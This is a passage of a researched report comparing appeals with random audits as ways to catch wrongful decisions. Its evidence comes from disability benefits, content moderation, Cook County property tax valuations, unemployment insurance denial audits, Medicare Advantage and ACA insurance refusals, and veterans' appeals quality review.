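At least six in ten of the PIP claimants whose reconsideration was unsuccessful did not go on to appeal. An older study, *Personal Independence Payment Claimant Research* (Barry, Blake and colleagues, 2018), gives some of their reasons. It used three waves of surveys and interviews from 2016 and 2017. The third wave, which covered reconsiderations and appeals, surveyed 1,205 people. Among those who had been unsuccessful at reconsideration and had not appealed, 37% said an appeal would be too stressful, 20% said they were too unwell, and 20% did not expect the award to change.

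Only the last of these reasons depends much on how strong a person's case is. In Shavell's model, people forgo review because they have little to gain from it. But a disability claimant who is too ill to face a tribunal is, if anything, more likely than others to qualify for the benefit.

### Why wronged people stay silent

Some people never notice the decision. One participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) doubted that anyone could call moderation successful "when most users have no knowledge of it". The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes surveys and interviews with social media users, many of them from marginalised groups, who believed that platforms had quietly hidden their posts. Researchers can hardly recruit people who suspect nothing, so surveys probably understate how often people miss these decisions.

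Even a user who gets a notice may not learn that software made the decision. Another participant in *Content Moderation Futures* had heard from other TikTok creators that the notice mentioned only a breach of the Community Guidelines. The notice had an appeal button but no longer had a box where users could give their reasons, and nobody knew what happened after they pressed the button.

Others know about the decision but not that they have a right to challenge it. In the survey by Barry and colleagues, 53% of claimants said their decision letter explained reconsideration clearly, yet only 23% knew how to request it. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) found similar confusion years later in interviews with 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not challenged their decision. Some of the 20 could not remember the letter mentioning a right to dispute the decision, although DWP's letters explain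 how to do so.

People also find it hard to judge whether a decision was wrong. A third of claimants in the older survey did not understand how DWP had reached its decision. Of those who asked the department to explain the letter, about half were no clearer afterwards. On social media, people may be too confident that a decision was wrong. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after they had lost a post, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Some of the others were surely right to object, but if most people who lose a post feel wronged, that feeling is weak evidence that an appeal is justified.

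There is less evidence that people fear retaliation. The British anti-poverty charity CPAG tells claimants to check the risks before they challenge a PIP decision, because a reconsideration can lower an award as well as raise it. A claimant with a small award has something to lose, unlike a seller whose account is already suspended. But this risk comes from the rules and is not a punishment for complaining.

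Distrust is a better documented reason for not appealing. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) ran a survey experiment with homeowners in Indiana to find out why minority owners appeal their property taxes less often. Lack of information and an expectation of discrimination both contributed. In a companion experiment, county assessors were less likely to help minority homeowners who wrote to them, so the distrust had some basis.

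Lack of time, poor health and language barriers make appealing harder for people who want to do it. One claimant in DWP's interviews spent an hour and 45 minutes on the phone before reaching an adviser, and another went into work while sick to print the form. Claimants who spoke English as a second language relied on relatives or translation apps to read their letters. Language problems also gave some of them a reason to appeal, since they can cause mistakes as well as make them harder to correct. One man's interpreter dropped off the line 20 minutes into his assessment, and he felt he had never properly explained his condition.

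Flagging places similar burdens on users. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) examined how accessible the reporting tools on Facebook and X were. Facebook had a page where users could follow their reports, but they could find it only by searching for its exact name. X offered no obvious way to learn a report's outcome. Some people reported the same thing again because they could not tell what had happened to the first report.

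People who expect to lose, or to hear nothing, have little reason to ask for review. The survey of 519 moderated social media users mentioned earlier (West, 2018, *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*) shows where that expectation may have come from. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that many of the 230 users who appealed got no instructions, and some never received an answer. Other users were on platforms that had no appeals process.

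The survey predates the DSA's requirement that platforms hear complaints. Its 44% appeal rate, far above TikTok's recent 6%, is a poor guide to users in general, because people who agree to answer questions about moderation are probably those who minded it most.

Several of DWP's interviewees had not challenged their decision because they thought it was fair or had never expected to qualify. A few of those who did ask for a reconsideration were angry and wanted to complain, whether or not the award changed. Claimants were especially likely to ask if they had scored zero points. Someone who narrowly missed the threshold may have a better case but be less likely to ask because they are less angry.

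### Property tax appeals in Cook County

Tax records show what a whole population did, including people who would never answer a survey. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, estimates the market value of every home and taxes owners in proportion. An owner who thinks the estimate is too high can appeal to the Assessor's Office and then to a Board of Review. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied who appealed and a change in how the county makes these estimates.

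Until 2018 the county used a simple statistical formula for each township, and staff adjusted the results by hand without keeping proper records. The final values were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too large a share of the tax. A new assessor introduced a machine-learning model with much more detailed location data, and the county began using it in Chicago in 2021. Staff still check values before the county mails them, but the model makes the first estimate, so the lesson applies to AI better than the PIP figures do.

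#### Who appealed and who won

Liu's appeal records cover 3.7 million annual valuations from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13.4% of them to the Assessor's Office, and half of those appeals ended in a lower value. The table compares homes of the same type in the same township and year. Its last two columns give percentage-point differences estimated with a statistical model, because Liu models how appeals vary with value and neighbourhood and does not list rates for each price band.

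| | Average | Home valued 2.7 times as high | Neighbourhood entirely Black or Hispanic, compared with one that has no such residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner appealed | 13.4% | +6.5 | −5.4 |
| Appeal succeeded | 50.4% | +22.9 | +7.7 |
| Average cut in value per appeal | 4.6% | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Appellant hired an agent | 61.9% | No clear difference | −12.4 |

The differences in the first two rows compound. Suppose one home is valued above the average and another below it, with the first valued at 2.7 times the second. Roughly 10 in 100 owners of homes at the higher value would win a reduction in a given year, compared with about 4 in 100 at the lower value.

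Some of this difference may be the sorting that Shavell predicted. Liu compares homes by the county's valuation. Overvaluing a home raises that valuation, and should also make its owner more likely to appeal and to win. But cheap homes were still overvalued relative to expensive ones after the reform, so if errors alone determined who appealed, owners of cheap homes should have appealed more. Owners of expensive homes can also save more tax for the same paperwork, which would give them a reason to appeal even when the error is small.

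The neighbourhood figures are harder to interpret. Owners in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods appealed less often, but their appeals succeeded more often and won larger reductions, even though fewer of them had professional help. Perhaps they appealed only when the overvaluation was obvious, which would leave many smaller mistakes unchallenged. But among equally priced homes, those in such neighbourhoods tended to have lower valuations, so some owners there may have had less reason to appeal. Liu could not observe which of the owners who did not appeal had been overvalued.

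#### Whether appeals undid the reform

In Chicago in 2020, a home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another was valued about 35% lower relative to its price. The new model cut that gap to about 19%. For homes priced at $200,000 and $543,000, if the cheaper one got the whole benefit, its valuation would fall by $39,000 and its tax by about $660 a year.

Owners of expensive homes appeal more and win more, so appeals could have reversed this gain. To check this, Liu repeated the analysis on 176,567 home sales, using the values that stood after each stage of appeal. A higher number means a larger improvement.

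| Valuation used | Reform's effect on the price gap | Average reduction from the mailed value |
|---|---|---|
| Mailed to owners, before appeals | 0.216 | None |
| After appeals to the Assessor's Office | 0.219 | 0.5% |
| After the Board of Review | 0.216 | 1.2% |

Appeals shifted some money towards owners of expensive homes, but too little to matter. Across all homes, including those with no appeal, a home valued 2.7 times as high as another got a reduction about 0.9 percentage points larger. The reform had moved relative valuations by about 19% in the other direction.

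Liu's method measures how Chicago changed compared with the suburbs, so it would miss a bias in appeals that was the same everywhere and in every year. Any such bias seems small, since Chicago's price gap in 2020 was almost identical before and after appeals.

The size of the reform's effect is uncertain because the study compares only three regions. The same model also did not clearly narrow the price gap in the suburbs. Valuations in the northern suburbs were already fairly accurate. In the southern suburbs, rising prices in cheap neighbourhoods had corrected part of the problem before the model arrived, but those prices stopped rising just as it took effect.

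Appeals in Cook County produced about 250,000 reductions in four years, which helped the owners who received them. The new model cut the average valuation error in Chicago from 40% to 28%, which also helped people who would never have appealed. This supports the earlier point that improving accuracy is a stronger alternative to appeals when software makes the decisions.

### Making appeals harder

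Shavell suggested fees to discourage people with weak cases. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested requiring effort from people who appeal instead of charging them a fee. Their field experiment was on r/pics, a Reddit picture-sharing forum with more than 29 million members, where banned users could appeal by messaging the volunteer moderators. Moderators had issued the bans, so the experiment is evidence about appeals, not about the accuracy of AI.

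Between April and August 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the usual process, in which moderators saw every message. The rest received an automatic reply with a link to a form that asked them to describe the rule they had broken, what they had done and how they would behave in future. They also had to say which of five sample comments the forum should allow. Moderators did not see an appeal until the user had finished the form, which typically took just under five minutes.

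| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Abusive appeals among those seen | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

When users had to complete a five-minute form before moderators saw their appeals, the moderators' queue shrank by 70% and most of the abuse disappeared, but the moderators granted almost as many appeals as they did without the form. They also answered a larger share of the appeals they saw. Atreja and colleagues trained a model on older appeals to predict success from a user's first message, and found that users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form.

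This resembles the separation in Shavell's model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, and with so few successful appeals, the experiment can't rule out that the form cut their number by around 40%.

No one reviewed the 311 appeals that users abandoned. Only 52 of these began with an abusive message. The other 259 came from people who were civil enough but still gave up. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that the English-language form may have discouraged people whose first language is not English.

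The form may have led users to abandon some good appeals without the results showing it. Moderators granted 32% of the appeals from users who finished the form, compared with 11% under the usual process. Part of that increase probably came from weaker cases dropping out, but the moderators also said the answers gave them useful context. If that context led them to grant some appeals they would otherwise have rejected, those extra successes could have offset the good appeals that users abandoned.

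A granted appeal didn't necessarily correct a mistake, either. The moderators wanted to see that a user understood the rules and would follow them in future. A user who had broken a rule and regretted it could answer every question, while one banned by mistake had no offence to describe and nothing to promise.

In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form wrote that they did not know why they were banned, although the ban message normally gave a reason. Atreja and colleagues responded by making users copy that reason into the form. Copying it helps someone who skimmed the message, but not someone who read it and still couldn't see what they had done wrong. A form for the bicycle seller would need to ask what the software had missed.

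### Making appeals easier

In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, a website with instructions for filing a property tax appeal and evidence about their own property. Half of the 645 households, chosen at random, also got an AI chatbot to answer questions about their case. Chatbot access raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

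The chatbot seems to have helped mainly with judgement, such as choosing which nearby homes made the best comparison, and many of the barriers above also involve judgement. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* cites an earlier trial in the same setting that mailed owners a step-by-step guide. The guide raised filing by about five percentage points, roughly half as much as the chatbot did.

The chatbot's effect was smaller among less-educated owners, minority owners and owners of cheaper homes, so the people who most needed help may have gained least, although the estimates for each group were imprecise. The sample was also unusually motivated. The researchers mailed 45,200 postcards, and about 1.4% of the invited households ended up in the trial. People who ignore a postcard may ignore a chatbot as well. The trial also measured how many people filed an appeal, not how many mistakes the county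 corrected.

The wording of a notice can matter as much as practical help. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, found that information about the expected financial gain from an appeal affected whether owners filed one. Telling them how often similar households or the richest 1% appealed had no effect. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, found that the expected saving and the trouble of filing both influence the decision. These are the gain and the cost in Shavell's model, so the model describes part of people's behaviour well.

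But people also respond to things unrelated to their own case. In *Paying Your Fair Share*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024) report an experiment in which homeowners who came to believe that other households paid a higher average tax rate were less likely to appeal, although their own valuations were no more accurate than before. Appeals in a county could therefore fall because taxpayers felt fairly treated compared with their neighbours, even if the county's software made just as many mistakes.

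Claimants in DWP's interviews suggested, among other things, enclosing a reconsideration form with the decision letter and letting people apply online. Several wanted to keep the telephone option because they found it easier to explain themselves aloud. DWP could test the first idea cheaply by enclosing the form with a random selection of letters. It would also need to track how many of the additional requests succeeded, since a higher request rate could come from people with weak cases.

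### Why people want an appeal they may never use

A capture rate measures corrected mistakes, but people may want a right to appeal for other reasons. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to measure how much each one affected the choices, a method called a conjoint experiment.

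| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants the AI has let through, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can ask for human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
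| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to five percentage points as negligible, and the result was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than three. This suggests that job seekers did not want an appeal only to correct mistakes, since it should then have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes.

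One explanation is that offering an appeal shows applicants respect by treating them as entitled to an answer, whatever that answer is. Wang and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people judged a process fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when it came too late to change the decision.

This is a serious argument for review on request. If a company replaced its appeals process with a random audit that led to more corrections, applicants would still lose a way to act on their own behalf, and the capture rate wouldn't measure that loss. Job seekers valued the bias audit less than half as much as the appeal. Their preference suggests that the people affected see an audit as a poor replacement for an appeal, though it doesn't make audits less useful for finding errors.

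The experiment's result could have other explanations. Job seekers may have assumed that a company with a bad system would also handle appeals badly, which would offset their greater need for an appeal. The appeals were imaginary, so they took no time and caused no stress, and the descriptions did not include how often appeals succeeded. Even the most accurate system rejected one in ten qualified applicants, so the result doesn't establish that people would value an appeal against software that almost never erred.

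If people value an appeal regardless of how much there is to correct, an organisation could win their approval with a process that corrects very little, though it is unclear how long that approval would last. Atreja and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people wrote appeals against hypothetical moderation decisions. The design of the appeals process made no difference to how fair they thought it was, but none of their appeals could succeed. Wang and colleagues asked people to choose a system before it had rejected them. People who have appealed and heard nothing, like some of West's respondents, may value the right to appeal much less.

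## Random audits that include decisions nobody appealed

US states have to check a random sample of the unemployment claims they refuse, whether or not the worker appealed. Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal oversight, paying a weekly benefit to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Because the sample includes refusals nobody challenged, the audits can be used to estimate how many of all refusals were wrong, which can't be done from appeal records.

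State employees make many of these decisions with help from computer systems that vary by state, so the audits don't measure the accuracy of AI. Refusing a worker for earning too little comes closest to an automated decision, because the agency mostly compares a wage record with a threshold.

### How a state audits a refusal

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the design. The audits of refusals, known as Denied Claims Accuracy, began in August 2001. Every week each state draws a few refusals by chance, and over a year it investigates about 150 of each of three types:

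- A monetary refusal means that the worker's wages or hours in an earlier period, usually a year, were too low.
- A separation refusal is about how the job ended, for example because the worker quit without good cause or lost the job for misconduct.
- A nonseparation refusal covers most other grounds, such as not looking for work, not being available for it or not sending in a required report.

An investigator then decides the case again. The investigator rereads the file, looks for missing information, and may question the worker, the employer and others. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary* acknowledges that the audits take far more time and money than ordinary decisions, which staff have to make quickly with whatever information they have.

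*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the workers' rights group National Employment Law Project, gives the national results for 2023. The department calls a wrongful refusal an "improper denial".

| Type of refusal | Refusals audited | Wrongful | Share of wrongful refusals the agency had already resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 11.26% | 13.10% |
| Separation | 7,719 | 11.05% | 2.20% |
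| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 12.94% | 10.45% |

About one refusal in eight or nine was wrong. The samples represent 1.43 million monetary and 3.30 million nonseparation refusals, so states wrongly refused about 590,000 claims of those two types alone. Agencies had corrected only a small share of these mistakes by the time the auditors finished.

### How many mistakes appeals had corrected

The last column of the table covers mistakes that agencies resolved themselves. The department also calculates an "adjusted" rate of wrongful refusals, which excludes these cases and those in which an appeal had found the worker eligible. The difference between the two rates is the share of refusals that were wrong but that the agency or an appeal had corrected before the audit ended.

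The department's 2020 summary gives both rates for the whole country from July 2019 to March 2020, the last nine months before the pandemic interrupted the audits. The last three columns below are calculated from its figures. The final column assumes that any correction the agency didn't make itself came from an appeal.

| Type of refusal | Wrongful | Wrongful and not yet corrected | Share of mistakes corrected | By the agency | By appeal alone |
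|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 17.68% | 14.19% | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| Separation | 10.25% | 7.05% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| Nonseparation | 13.11% | 9.36% | 29% | 20% | 9% |

These rates apply to about 3.3 million refusals, of which about 432,000 were wrong. By the end of the audit, agencies and appeals had corrected about 118,000 of the wrong refusals (27%). Appeals accounted for about 42,000 of those corrections, or 10% of all wrong refusals.

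The capture rate counts only corrections that someone asked for, and at that point it was probably between 10% and 27%. Some of the agencies' own corrections must have started with a worker who phoned to say that a former employer was missing from the wage record. Others will have come from routine checks.

Appeals did much more to correct wrongful separation refusals than wrongful monetary ones. A worker whose employer dismissed her but says she quit knows that the refusal rests on a false statement, while a worker who receives a page of quarterly wage totals may not see that one is too low. States often hold workers partly responsible for wrongful monetary refusals because the notice lists the wages used and tells them to report mistakes, but many evidently don't report them.

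Agencies have since become less likely to catch their own mistakes, if 2020 and 2023 are typical years. The share they resolved fell for all three types, including from 11% to 2% for separation refusals.

#### Why this is not the final capture rate

Neither the adjusted rate nor the share that agencies resolved shows how many wronged workers eventually won. The standard is to complete 85% of refusal audits within 90 days. If a worker's appeal is still waiting for a hearing when the audit closes, the refusal counts as uncorrected even if she wins the following week. The final capture rate must therefore be higher than the rate on the day of the audit, but these figures don't show by how much.

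Following the audited workers for another year would not show whether they would have appealed without the audit. When investigators find a mistake, the agency pays the worker if the law allows it, so she no longer needs to appeal. Leaving her unpaid to see whether she would appeal would be indefensible.

A state could instead use its complete appeal records to count every refusal from a given year that was eventually reversed on appeal, then divide that count by the number of wrongful refusals estimated from the audits. Auditors would not consider some of the reversed refusals mistakes, but the result would include late appeals and wouldn't depend on what happened to the few hundred people in the sample.

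### Mistakes that workers could not have noticed

Random audits can also find faults that the people affected cannot recognise. States normally count wages from the first four of the last five completed quarters. A worker who started a job recently can have earned too little in those quarters and still qualify under the "alternative base period", which uses the last four completed quarters. By 2023, 39 states had such a rule, but only 39% of the workers refused for low wages in those states received a decision under it, according to the department's figures in *Workers Denied*.

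A worker who has never heard of the second test has no reason to think the agency skipped it. She sees, correctly, that her wages in the first period were too low, and she accepts the refusal, so an appeal log would contain almost no trace of the problem.

The audits also show how much harm such a fault does. In California, auditors found some error in 97% of monetary refusals, but only 26% of the refusals were wrongful. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were procedural, in that staff had not applied the alternative test properly but the worker would have been refused anyway. Checking only whether staff followed the procedure would have made almost every refusal look defective, while checking only outcomes would not have shown why some were wrongful.

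#### What the agency's second looks reveal

The monetary refusals of 2023 show the selection problem that makes appeal records hard to use. In about a third of cases, the agency had recalculated the worker's eligibility separately from the audit. Auditors found that 22% of these refusals were wrongful, compared with 6% of the rest.

O'Rourke suggests that agencies recalculate the harder cases, such as those with incomplete wage records. For instance, an employer may have treated a worker as an independent contractor and so not reported her wages to the state. An overall error rate estimated from the recalculated cases would be almost twice the true figure of 11%. Checking only those cases would also have missed about 60,000 of the 161,000 wrongful monetary refusals, more than a third, because there were so many cases the agency didn't recalculate.

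#### Whether a second reader would have caught them

Auditors record what the agency had done about each problem before the audit. In 2023, the agency had spotted the relevant issue in half of the wrongful separation refusals but taken the wrong action. Another official might have decided those cases correctly from the same file.

In 45% of the wrongful monetary refusals, by contrast, the agency had followed its procedures and could not have detected the mistake. A second official with the same incomplete wage record would probably have refused the claim too. Correcting these mistakes requires a new fact, and the worker is often the easiest person to get it from. An appeal has an advantage here if the worker can tell from the notice which fact is missing.

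### What the audits miss

A sample of 150 refusals gives only a rough error rate for one state. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) includes an example report for an imaginary state, in which auditors completed 128 monetary cases and found 11.55% of refusals wrongful, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. One year's audit might not show that a state's error rate had doubled from 6% to 12%.

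Some differences are too large for chance to be a good explanation. In 2023, Georgia's rate for monetary refusals was 35%, compared with 11% nationally. But Georgia's rate is not clearly worse than California's 26%, since each could be off by seven or eight points. The department also warns against ranking states, because their laws differ and stricter or more complicated rules create more opportunities for mistakes.

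The samples quickly become too small to be useful when an analyst divides them up to find the cause of a problem. California's auditors put the error rate for refusals about job searches at 30% after looking at only eight of them. To find out whether a particular software rule was at fault, a state would have to draw a separate, larger sample of the refusals that the rule produced.

#### The missing interviews

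In the 2024 audits, investigators did not interview the worker in 56% of monetary cases, 50% of separation cases and 41% of nonseparation cases, compared with 19% in audits of paid claims. Someone receiving a benefit has a good reason to answer questions about it, while someone turned away months ago may have found a job, moved or lost patience with the agency.

The U.S. Department of Labor says that non-response causes no significant bias because investigators can get information elsewhere. This argument is more convincing for payments than for refusals. Payroll records can show that a claimant was secretly working, but they are unlikely to show that a worker quit because a supervisor harassed her. If she doesn't answer, the investigator must rely mainly on the employer's account and may uphold a refusal that an interview would have overturned. So the audits probably miss some wrongful refusals,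 and they may miss the most among people who are also least likely to appeal, such as those who struggle with English or have no settled address.

#### What counts as a mistake

Auditors judge each refusal against the state's own law, rules and written policies. This is the right standard for checking whether staff followed instructions, but it doesn't catch bad policies. If a state's written policy misinterpreted the law, every refusal that followed the policy would pass.

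They also investigate only the agency's reason for refusing the claim. If it refused a man because he quit, they do not check whether he had earned enough to qualify. Some people counted as wrongly refused were therefore not owed any money. Among the wrongful refusals in the 2020 audits, no payment was due in 12% of monetary cases, 21% of separation cases and 31% of nonseparation cases.

Some of those workers were ineligible for another reason. Others had lost the money because workers must keep filing a claim every week while they appeal, and they had not done so. A worker who reasonably sees no point in claiming a benefit the agency has refused can win the appeal and still get nothing for the weeks without a claim. O'Rourke recommends that agencies explain this requirement when they refuse a claim.

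The sample can also leave out decisions that it should cover. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, several states left some eligible refusals off the lists from which they drew their samples. People who give up on an application before the agency decides, perhaps because the form is too confusing, appear in neither the audit nor the appeal statistics.

#### Finding a mistake too late to fix it

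A mistake may stay uncorrected even after auditors confirm it. Many states have "finality" rules that prevent a decision from being changed after a certain time. In the 2020 audits, these and similar legal limits blocked correction in 9% of wrongful monetary refusals, 21% of wrongful separation refusals and 11% of wrongful nonseparation refusals. In Georgia in 2023, they blocked correction in more than a quarter of wrongful monetary refusals.

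Finality rules protect employers and agencies from endless disputes. But when the only evidence of a mistake comes from the state's own audit, these rules stop the state from paying someone it knows it wrongly refused. An organisation that designs its own audit could avoid this by letting auditors reopen any decision they sample.

Most workers who are wrongly refused are never in the audit sample. Auditors examined about 23,000 refusals in 2023 and, at the national error rates, would have found about 2,700 wrongful ones, less than half a percent of the mistakes states made that year. Appeals correct many times that number, even early in the process. The audits help other workers only if the state uses them to change its procedures. This does not seem to have happened much, as error rates have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011.

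### Mistakes in the claimant's favour

The same programme audits 360 payments a year in each of the ten smallest states and 480 in each of the others. Like Meta's sampling of what its users see, these audits can reveal wrongful approvals that nobody flagged. The U.S. Department of Labor estimates that 14.41% of the money paid in the 2024 reporting year was improper, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

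Overpayments usually account for almost all of the money involved in payment errors. In the nine months covered by the 2020 audits, states overpaid about $1.78 billion and underpaid people who were receiving benefits by about $91 million, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1. Claimants have reason to appeal only the underpayments. Employers have some reason to contest wrongful approvals, since benefits paid to former staff can raise their taxes. But an employer can't easily know whether someone it laid off has since started working elsewhere.

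States could not have detected 87% of the overpaid money through their normal procedures. Auditors found much of it by interviewing claimants at length and checking with employers what claimants had earned and why they had left their jobs. Having a second official review every payment would have prevented little of this overpayment unless that official also contacted employers and claimants.

Federal law requires programmes to report an improper payment rate below 10%, but wrongful refusals don't count towards that rate, and the audits don't put a dollar value on them. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that estimated wrongful refusals cost workers more than 3% of all regular state benefits paid. A state under pressure to meet the 10% limit could refuse more doubtful claims. Its improper payment rate would fall, and the additional wrongful refusals would appear only in a separate table that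 has no such limit.

### Medicare Advantage

US health insurance has a random audit and appeal figures from the same year, so the two can be compared. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' versions of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. The plans pay for some treatments only if the insurer has approved them in advance, which is called "prior authorisation". Insurers' staff and doctors make many of these decisions, with varying help from software.

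The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused in the first week of June 2019 (*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care*, 2022). Doctors who reviewed the files found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them.

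Patients and their doctors appealed 7.5% of refused requests in 2019, according to the insurers' appeal figures published by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Since then, insurers have fully or partly reversed roughly four in five appealed refusals.

Out of every 1,000 refusals in 2019, about 130 were wrongful and 75 led to an appeal. Appeals could therefore have corrected at most 58% of the mistakes, even if every appeal had concerned a wrongful refusal and succeeded. If four in five had succeeded, they would have corrected 60 of the 130, or 46%.

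The true share was probably well below 46%, because many successful appeals must have concerned refusals outside the 13% that the inspector general counted as mistakes. A refusal counted only if the file showed that the patient qualified. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends in a scan that was missing from the original request, and that refusal would not have been counted. If half of the 60 successful appeals were of this kind, appeals corrected only 23% of the mistakes.

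The ceiling is uncertain. With a sample of 250, the share of wrongful refusals could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 17%, which puts the ceiling between about 35% and 67%. The sample also comes from one week at large insurers, while the appeal figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers for a year.

Insurers reverse about 80% of the refusals that people appeal, but only 13% of refusals in a random sample were wrongful. Treating the reversal rate as an error rate would overestimate the problem about sixfold. An insurer that instead cited the share of all its refusals that it reverses, about 6%, would underestimate the problem by more than half.

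#### Refusals to pay

Few people appeal when the insurer refuses to pay for treatment a patient has already had. The same inspector general's earlier report, *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns About Service and Payment Denials* (2018), covered both kinds of refusal from 2014 to 2016. Patients and providers appealed 1% of them to the first level, and insurers reversed the refusal in 75% of the appeals they decided. In the 2019 sample, reviewers found that 18% of refused payments met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. If the earlier refusals were wrong about as often, appeals corrected at most around 4% of the mistakes. This estimate combines data from different years, so it is much weaker evidence than the comparison for 2019.

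A doctor's office or hospital often handles payment disputes, and it may decide that contesting a $90 bill isn't worth an hour of a clerk's time. In Shavell's model, that choice is reasonable for each bill, even if the same small mistake affects thousands of them. The inspector general traced some of the wrongful payment refusals to software that insurers had not programmed or updated correctly, and mistakes of that kind repeat.

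Many of the wrongful refusals of treatment happened instead because insurers applied medical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules. For example, an insurer might require an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. Internal reviewers who apply the same criteria will uphold such refusals on appeal.

#### More recent figures

Many people depend on these appeals. Medicare Advantage plans refused more than 2 million requests in 2021, or 6%, according to The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* (2024). The share of refusals that people appeal rose to nearly 12% in 2023, according to KFF.

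MedCity News' *KFF* (2026), which reports on a newer analysis by the research organisation, puts refusals of standard requests at 12% in 2025. That figure covers only 14 insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not prove that refusals have doubled. It comes from data that a 2024 federal rule requires insurers to post on their websites. The data include approval and refusal rates but not which services insurers refuse most often. Without an audit of the refusals, nobody can tell from those rates whether an insurer that refuses 12% of requests is stricter than its rivals, receives worse requests or makes more mistakes.

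### Insurance plans on the ACA marketplaces

Appeals are rarer still among people who buy their own insurance through the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that insurers on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks that year, and that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims.

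Even if every appeal had succeeded, insurers would have reversed fewer than 1% of refusals on appeal. If 10% of refusals were wrong, appeals corrected less than a tenth of the mistakes. The 10% is an assumption, because the appeal figures don't include a random audit that would measure the real error rate.

Some mistakes get corrected without an appeal. A claim here is normally a bill for treatment already given, and if the insurer refuses it because of a wrong code, the doctor's office can often correct the code and resubmit the claim. So although the appeals system reaches few refusals, fewer patients had to pay a bill the insurer owed than the low appeal rate suggests.

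Patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can sometimes take the case to an outside reviewer. They did so at least 5,881 times in 2024, or in 4% of the appeals that insurers had rejected, which implies that about 141,000 rejected appeals went no further. Not every dispute qualifies for outside review, but 4% is far lower than the share for the British disability benefit, where about four in ten people who lost at the first stage went on to a tribunal.

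Refusal rates among marketplace insurers ranged from 1% to 54% in 2023, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. The insurers with the highest rates may be refusing valid claims or receiving many invalid ones. So few patients appeal that their appeals give a regulator little help in telling which. Auditors could begin to find out by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen refusals from each insurer.

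### When random review changes nothing

Reviewing a sample of decisions before they go out might combine the advantages of an audit and an appeal, since reviewers could correct mistakes as well as count them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals did this for years. The board rules on appeals from veterans whose benefit claims the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused. Its judges and lawyers write the decisions, so its experience is evidence about how organisations review their work, not about AI.

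The board randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. Staff lawyers read each one, and if they found a mistake, the judge could correct it before the veteran received the decision. A veteran who still disagreed could appeal to a federal court, which could send the case back to the board (a remand).

The drafts the lawyers read were chosen at random, so Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, 2020) could treat the programme as a natural experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been equally good before review. If review removed mistakes, the court should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions. They found no appreciable difference between the two groups.

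Their explanation is that the programme was better suited to producing a reassuring statistic than to correcting decisions. The board used the reviews to report an accuracy rate, typically above 90%. Every mistake a reviewer recorded lowered that rate, so the board had a reason to define mistakes narrowly. Its reviewers applied a more forgiving standard than the court and passed many drafts the court later found inadequate.

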